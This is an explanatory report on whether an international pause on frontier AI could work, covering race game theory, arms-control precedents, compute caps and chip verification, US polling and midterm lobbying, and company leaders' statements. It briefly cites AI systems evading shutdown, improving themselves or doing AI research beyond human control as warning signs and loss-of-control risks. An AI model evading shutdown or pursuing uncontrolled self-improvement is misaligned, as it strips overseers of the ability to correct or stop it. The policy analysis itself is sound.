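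Deterrence would probably only buy time. Like a long pause, it would get harder to maintain as better chips and training methods made large data centres unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* prefers an agreement, but it doesn't reject deterrence despite these problems, because a race could also lead to nuclear war.

The case against a moratorium also contains a tension. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a treaty because nobody could verify it, yet their own plan requires each state to know what its rivals are building. If spies can identify the data centre to sabotage, they may also be able to tell when a country is breaking a pause on very large training runs.

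### What each side believes, and what China wants

Part of the dispute is about the chance of losing control. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, the median researcher puts the chance of human extinction at about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on a similar scale. Amodei and Musk have given figures of 10 per cent or more. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a loss of control highly likely if anyone lets AI systems carry out AI research at full speed without people. If a country thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 5 per cent chance of disaster makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, while a 15 per cent chance makes it an assurance game.

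People also differ in how much risk they will accept to avoid defeat. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent.

People also disagree about whether the first country to build AGI would win for good. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might benefit from copying the first, which would reduce the reason to hurry.

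The case for racing also assumes that China is racing, or soon will be, and the evidence for this is weak. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, examined China's public statements, investment and use of resources. According to *Against racing to AGI*, he found no support for the view that China was racing to AGI. The paper adds that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between the two countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. All of this would be unlikely in an all-out race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

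On the other side, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." It cited Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government does, or that it would refuse to restrain Alibaba if the United States restrained its own companies.

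Chinese leaders have also talked about the danger. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, although the philosophy teacher who reports this admits that it is hard for an outsider to interpret. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote in 2025 that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. Such statements are easy to make, and a government that planned to race would also have reason to make them.

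A supporter of racing can reply that even if China isn't racing now, it could start once it sees what AGI is worth, as Aschenbrenner expects. But an American race could itself persuade China to start, and the United States would then face the rival it had feared. China's apparent lack of interest also has a drawback for a pause. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has little reason to race for it or to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres to prevent it.

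## Could a pause be checked? From arms control to AI chips

A government that wanted a pause might still refuse one because it thought a rival could cheat undetected. Anthropic described this problem in June 2026, when it called for a way to slow or stop AI work by common agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic also worried about time, since the inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build.

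*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on an online forum, concludes that no rational country could pause. A country could build an AI powerful enough to win the race while its work still looked like ordinary research, whereas everyone knows within minutes when a nuclear weapon is used. The essay applies minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome leaves the least to regret. A country that pauses might end up permanently dominated by a rival that cheated, which is worse than the limited punishment it would risk by cheating itself.

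This rule ignores how likely each outcome is. It leads to the same decision whether the chance of successful cheating is one in two or one in a million, so only perfect inspection could satisfy it.

Imperfect inspection can deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone is worth 4, a joint pause 3 and a joint race 1. Suppose a country that catches the other cheating early enough can start racing too. The cheat then gets 1 if caught in time and 4 otherwise, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is above one third. If racing alone is worth 30 instead of 4, that chance must be above 93 per cent. Inspection must therefore be much better to deter a country that expects superintelligence to bring total dominance than one that expects a modest lead.

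### Three attempts to control weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb. The officials and scientists who had prepared an earlier version didn't trust inspection alone, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any run by a country would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

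The United States was the only country with the bomb. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had after the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

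Better instruments would not have settled that dispute. Schelling's method of dividing a deal into small steps might have helped, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he may not have wanted a deal, whatever the order of its steps. In that case, the problem between the two countries was closer to deadlock than to a lack of trust.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached agreement on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 by leaving out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to verify. They had spent years discussing a ban on all tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three and suspected that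 the inspectors would be spies. The treaty avoided this dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not end testing. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. A pause that covered only large training runs could similarly lead developers to put their effort into better algorithms instead.

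The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

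Sceptics also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and credits American protection of allies with doing more to stop the spread. But three of those four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. North Korea left in 2003, a decade after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. Iraq is a better example of inspection failing, because it ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s while it was a member and inspectors visited only the sites it had declared.

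### When inspection reveals too much

Inspection can also fail because it reveals too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to reassure a country's rivals, but not so much that they put the country in danger. If, on a scale of intrusiveness from 0 to 10, the rival needs at least a 6 to be confident and the inspected country can safely allow only a 4, they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

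One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors needed wide access to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, but the same access could help the United States find and attack him. American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off among the great powers between the world wars and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these three arms races together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

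By this reasoning, the most useful inspection methods reveal whether a country is complying and little else. The Partial Test Ban had this advantage because a monitoring station could detect an atmospheric test without revealing how the bomb worked.

The trade-off is severe for AI. An inspector who reads a company's code to confirm that it isn't training a new model could take home its training methods. A list of data centres could be used to choose targets for sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe countries are already prepared to sabotage one another's projects.

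AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This would not depend on any new invention and is probably the best way to detect forbidden research, but it would expose a lot of the companies' work. The country with the better research would give away more, and if the agreement collapsed, its rival would resume the race with much of what the leader knew.

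### What inspectors could see, and what they could miss

Chip production is the easiest part of AI development to watch. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm. Some factories make both AI chips and phone chips, but the chips differ enough for inspectors to tell apart, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a worldwide halt.

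The largest data centres are also hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably spent four to six months training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. A single Nvidia H100, the chip many proposals use as a unit of measurement, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

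Sixteen H100s are hard to detect because they draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger. Research on better algorithms is even harder to detect, because much of it takes place in researchers' heads and in small experiments. The use of existing models is also hard to check, because a data centre where an AI answers customers' questions looks the same from outside as one where it is helping to design its successor.

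Inspectors could learn more from instruments attached to the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether power readings can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI. It uses 930 genuine five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200 and another 680 designed to mislead. This approach fits Coe and Vaynman's condition well, since a power reading reveals far less about a model than its code does. But an inspector could know that a chip is running a model without knowing whether the model is doing AI research.

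*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures against company records. The companies would then limit the share they use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosive burst of AI progress by a year. Auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and a company could often describe such an experiment as safety work.

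### A treaty that limits training

Most proposals for a pause limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would measure training runs by their number of arithmetic operations and apply these rules:

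- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring, and developers may use only approved methods.
- Smaller runs require no approval.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Inspectors would first find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise visits, then track every new chip from the factory. At first they would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, they might do some of the checking through tamper-resistant devices built into the chips. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

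Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using such models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous.

The size of the limit also determines how much cheating inspectors need to catch. An H100 working at half its rated speed does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that speed, training would take roughly this long:

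| Operations in the training run | 16 chips | 32,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval needed above this) | 1 week | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (forbidden above this) | 2 years | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁷ (roughly the scale that Fithian's figures suggest for GPT-6 Astra) | 2,000 years | 1 year | 4 months |

Thirty-two thousand H100s would cost about $1 billion at the 2025 price, and smugglers have moved chips on that scale. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a way to authorise chips over mobile networks, cites a report that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In October 2026, American police arrested the owner of a Californian server company, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators reconstructed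 such cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. A buyer who had gathered $1 billion of smuggled chips in one place could have exceeded the treaty's upper limit in a working day, but would have needed about a year to match Astra.

These cases are a warning about export controls more than about a pause. The American rules govern sales but don't track where chips go afterwards, as registration would, and the Chinese government had not agreed to help enforce them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods the United States could introduce within about a year to check where chips are, who is using them and what for. They add that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

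A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a cheater would need more chips for longer. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training run so small that no one can police it. But a higher limit would leave less time to respond. *AI Breakout Time* argues that more capable models speed up work on their successors, so a cheater who starts from a higher level reaches a dangerous one sooner.

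### Old chips and better algorithms

Some critics of the MIRI plan doubt the need to find existing chips, because new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Iraq's undeclared sites support them on this point.

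Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, which requires no approval, could reach the capability that takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

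Compute limits also rest on the assumption that models become more capable mainly through larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a finished model reason longer before it answers. Scher and colleagues accept that such a shift could undermine their agreement if governments wait too long.

They propose restricting the research itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for banned work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the treaty allows.

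The research rules are the part of the treaty that most resembles the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet programme employed about as many people as Scher and colleagues hope to monitor, and its size stayed hidden for some 15 years until a defector revealed it. But an AI treaty would have inspectors, which the biological weapons ban lacked, and a banned algorithm is less dangerous if no one can run it on many chips. The research rules would be weak on their own, but they might slow progress even if some people broke them, provided that the controls on chips held.

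Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and that inspections could leak sensitive information. But they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because ten or fewer people might control the technology.

Existing models may require limits too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from MIRI, notes that authorities may have to restrict inference to prevent uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Scher and colleagues would rather stop before anyone trains a model that can do much of that research, because controlling its use would require more invasive inspection. By late 2026, companies were already using AI for a growing part of their research, which was one of the main difficulties with the plan.

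A treaty that leaves chip factories running also gets harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Larsen. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, but computing power would keep growing. If it doubled every year, a country that secretly diverted a fixed share of its chips could do in 11 days at the end of the pause what would have taken a year at the start.

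### The hardwired pause

Stopping chip production would slow that clock. *We need a hardware moratorium now* had already called hardware the only physical choke point. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a less drastic version, which they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The pause would last about ten years.

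Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, so a chip with the weights fixed in its circuits can run the model but can't train it. Other inference-only chips would restrict the operations that training depends on, or run only models that had passed safety tests. The company Taalas already makes chips for particular models and claims it can ship a new version about two months after it receives the weights. Such chips make little commercial sense while new models keep replacing old ones, but a pause would make them a safer investment.

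Like the ban on national atomic plants in Baruch's plan, this rule would simplify inspection. An inspector who found a factory making training-capable chips would not have to work out how the owner planned to use them.

The existing chips would remain a problem until new ones replaced them. Fithian argues that governments could find most of them because companies record such expensive equipment when they buy it and when they claim tax deductions for it. In the meantime, inspectors would check that nobody was using them for training. He admits that the tools for this will take time to become reliable, but he is reassured that anyone trying to go well beyond Astra would have to divert a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. In *Mint*, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday concede that countries might not keep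 to a pause without a complete enough count of chips.

They also concede that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and that how long the pause could last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. It might not last long. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take two after ten years. If efficiency grew 1.5 times a year, the same run would still take about 1,700. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly with fewer chips for experiments, but a ten-year pause would require it to improve much more slowly, or require limits on research as well.

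Inference-only chips wouldn't stop existing models from doing research either. Holliday says a model couldn't train its successor on such chips. But it could still look for better training methods, which someone could use on hidden chips or after the pause ended. The proposal would allow some research on training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where scientists would have to declare their work.

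China might also learn to make the chips itself. Fithian says it has come closer than any other country to building a complete supply chain, but it still needs foreign parts and can make only the second-best kind of lithography machine. He thinks a determined superpower outside the agreement could keep scaling up its AI industry, though others could slow it down considerably. Eichengreen and his co-authors also worry that the companies with approved models would become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

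The proposal assumes that each government wants to pause if it can confirm that the other has. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei did not share that wish in November 2026, when he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Even if both governments wanted one, they would face a version of the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko. By Fithian's account, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If production stopped first and existing chips were retired later, China would have to give up its chance to catch up while the United States kept its larger stock. If the United States had to retire its chips first, it would give up its lead before it knew whether China had declared all of its own. The two countries could retire chips in small matching batches, but they would have to agree on whether each side should retire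 the same number of chips or the same share of its stock.

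## Voters who favour slowing down and the lobbying against it, 2023 to 2026

Even a treaty with perfect inspection would need governments willing to sign it. In the United States, most voters have told pollsters since at least 2023 that they favour slowing AI development, but Congress has not acted on this.

One explanation is Olson's account of organised minorities. Suppose a one-year pause would be worth $1,000 to each of 260 million American adults and would cost ten companies and investors $10 billion each. The public would gain $260 billion and the ten would lose $100 billion. But if $10 million of lobbying could move the chance of a pause by one percentage point in either direction, a company that spent it to lower the chance would save $100 million on average, while a voter who spent it to raise the chance would gain $10.

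### What Americans tell pollsters

About two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterms thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October, a third of adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

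Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Among Republicans, 54 per cent said too quickly.

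In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted between 16 and 18 September, most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Those two wishes conflict if the United States slows down alone, but not if China slows down even more. The poll is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause that binds only American companies.

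People may be more willing to ban the most powerful systems. In an October study by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (reported in Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

The wording of the questions matters. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent in a Harris poll in spring 2025 wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Both questions mention a drawback of going slowly, but few people will say they are against being careful or getting things right.

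Public opinion favoured slowing AI development well before the AI hacking incidents of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of 1,001 people polled by YouGov in July 2023 preferred to slow it down and 8 per cent to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* notes that the poll came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. That might have cast doubt on the result, but polls paid for by news organisations have since found much the same.

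### How much the issue weighs in an election

Voters can favour slowing down AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. A few days before the midterms, Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Voters who did care most about AI had no obvious party to choose. In the Associated Press poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

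By contrast, 56 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But a voter can call many issues major, and the question combined AI with data centres, so it also counted people angry about their electricity bills.

No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. The groups that favoured regulation did best when they talked about jobs, children's safety and data centres instead of extinction.

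### The money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants light federal rules to replace state laws, and it borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a huge fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), one affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a non-profit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Meta formed a separate committee, partly to fight state regulation.

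Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's main fund raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

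NDTV Profit gives these totals for the midterms:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Politico's lower count, which ynet relays, gives $44.4 million for the groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side.

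Leading the Future's high success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks fought mainly in the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises.

The industry's best-known victory came in June, when Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The victory also set the industry back, because safety advocates mobilised, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million that he had planned to give. In the last weeks before the November vote, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to keep Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, in office. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and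 Wendler, 2026) reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans did badly across the country, so AI was probably not the only reason. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

The industry did not easily outspend its opponents, mostly because one company, Anthropic, paid for so much of their campaign. A simple reading of Olson would have predicted otherwise, but he recognised that a member who values a collective good highly enough may provide it alone. Anthropic is itself a frontier developer, however, and critics of such companies suspect them of wanting rules that shut out rivals. Public First asked for stricter oversight, which is much less than a pause.

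The industry also has the easier task. To pass, a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Its opponents can stop it with only 41 senators, or with a president willing to veto it and enough support in Congress to sustain the veto. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters of the 60-vote rule after the election.

### Bills to stop AI, and a bill to stop regulation

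In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The statement set no time limit, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but it did not cover less capable systems.

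The Future of Life Institute (2025) also surveyed Americans that autumn. Majorities thought the benefits of superhuman AI were a good reason to develop it and the risks were a good reason not to. People who knew more about AI were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop it, which is evidence against the idea that the public is cautious only out of ignorance. Because the institute is a campaign group, its survey deserves less weight than those that news organisations paid for.

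In September 2026, eleven months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop, own or finance superintelligence, or any system that shows warning signs such as evading shutdown or improving itself, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). It would also direct the government to seek an international agreement. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it and seize their assets.

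The bill would also pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a safety review running (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). That limit is ten times the upper limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, but probably about a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

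Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the midterms, in which Democrats won control of both. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its sponsors, urged her party to take up a pause first in the new Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax," could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

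State legislators had tried milder measures. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry objected, and in 2025 he signed a weaker law that relies on published safety plans. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, Bores's bill in New York would also have required developers to ensure that their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

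The industry has lost in Congress too. In 2025 its allies put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of such a ban tried again that September with a separate House bill. Lobbying seems to work less well when legislators must vote openly on a single question that their voters understand, which is one reason lobbyists prefer to avoid a vote.

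### Why neighbours organised

Local campaigns against data centres have won pauses and limits, but the national majority that favours slowing down has not. By December 2025, towns or counties in at least 14 states had temporarily stopped data-centre development (Ruddock, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, 2025). On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other counts differ by a few measures.

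Olson's theory fits these campaigns well. A data centre has few neighbours, and each of them has a lot to lose from noise, traffic, or pressure on the water and power supply. They can also see what each person's effort achieves. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed 212 valid signatures to put a limit on the ballot, but officials accepted only 192 of the first 301. With hours left, the campaigners went out again and finished with 229, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. The vote went ahead because a few people spent an afternoon collecting signatures. More than 76 per cent of voters then supported the limit, and they only had to mark a ballot at an election many would have attended anyway.

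The developers lost despite the money spent on their side. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but the local campaigns' success would be impressive even if the true ratio were much lower.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. About 75 per cent of its voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The town has about 940 people, and its mayor expected a data centre already under construction there to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). That is about $1,750 per resident. The benefit, like the cost, was concentrated in the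 town, and the local chamber of commerce warned that the measure would raise taxes.

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had encouraged data centres to come to the state, paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit. The pause served more than the data centres' neighbours, because a strained grid affects nearly everyone who uses it. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building data centres.

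None of this shows that voters can organise for a pause on AI. A town that keeps out a data centre escapes the noise even if the company builds it in the next county, but it isn't protected from a dangerous model trained there. Most campaigners also weren't trying to stop AI research. The ballot measures came mainly from worries like the cost of electricity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June, 77 per cent worried that AI would make electricity more expensive (Reuters, 2026).

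### Do local limits slow frontier AI or move it?

Limits on data centres have so far probably moved construction more than slowed it. Many of the November measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a set period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Twenty-five megawatts could power about 35,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling. That many chips could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in about a year. The Texas pause covered only new connections, so it did not affect the Texas site where OpenAI probably trained Astra.

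One of the stricter measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). If whole states with plentiful land and power followed, companies would run short of easy places to build. But existing sites should then face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents, according to National Law Review, so the limits could strengthen the leading developers and hold back newcomers.

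In Mint, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that a slower build-out would still slow the development of frontier models. Investors who expect computing power to be scarce would want it used to earn money from customers, leaving less for developing new models. This is plausible for a company under pressure to show revenue, but one that expects the first self-improving AI to win everything might raise prices for customers and keep the chips for research. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on the share of computing power used to develop new capabilities would at least prevent that.

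## The heads of AI companies offer to slow down if others do, January to September 2026

The heads of frontier developers could slow down work at their own companies at any time, without a vote in Congress. During 2026, several said they wanted to if their rivals did the same.

### From impossible to preferable

In a 2025 interview, Amodei said that he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing AI. He thought a pause was "just not possible" because America's adversaries would build the technology anyway and too much money was at stake. Even when he proposed mild measures, he said, he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against" him.

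One critic pointed out that Anthropic's claim that no halt could work fit poorly with what the company had written in March 2023. Anthropic said then that if AI safety proved close to unsolvable, its job would be to sound the alarm and help the world stop dangerous development. It added that it should act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. Anthropic may therefore have to ask for a halt one day, and announcing that none could work weakens its case for one.

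At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer to slow down or pause if everyone joined. Amodei thought the obstacle was the lack of an enforceable deal with China. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he argued, he and Hassabis could settle the pace between them, and he was confident they would. His argument left out Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Stating a preference for a joint pause also didn't commit either man to pausing, since even a player who would defect in a prisoner's dilemma prefers a joint pause to a joint race.

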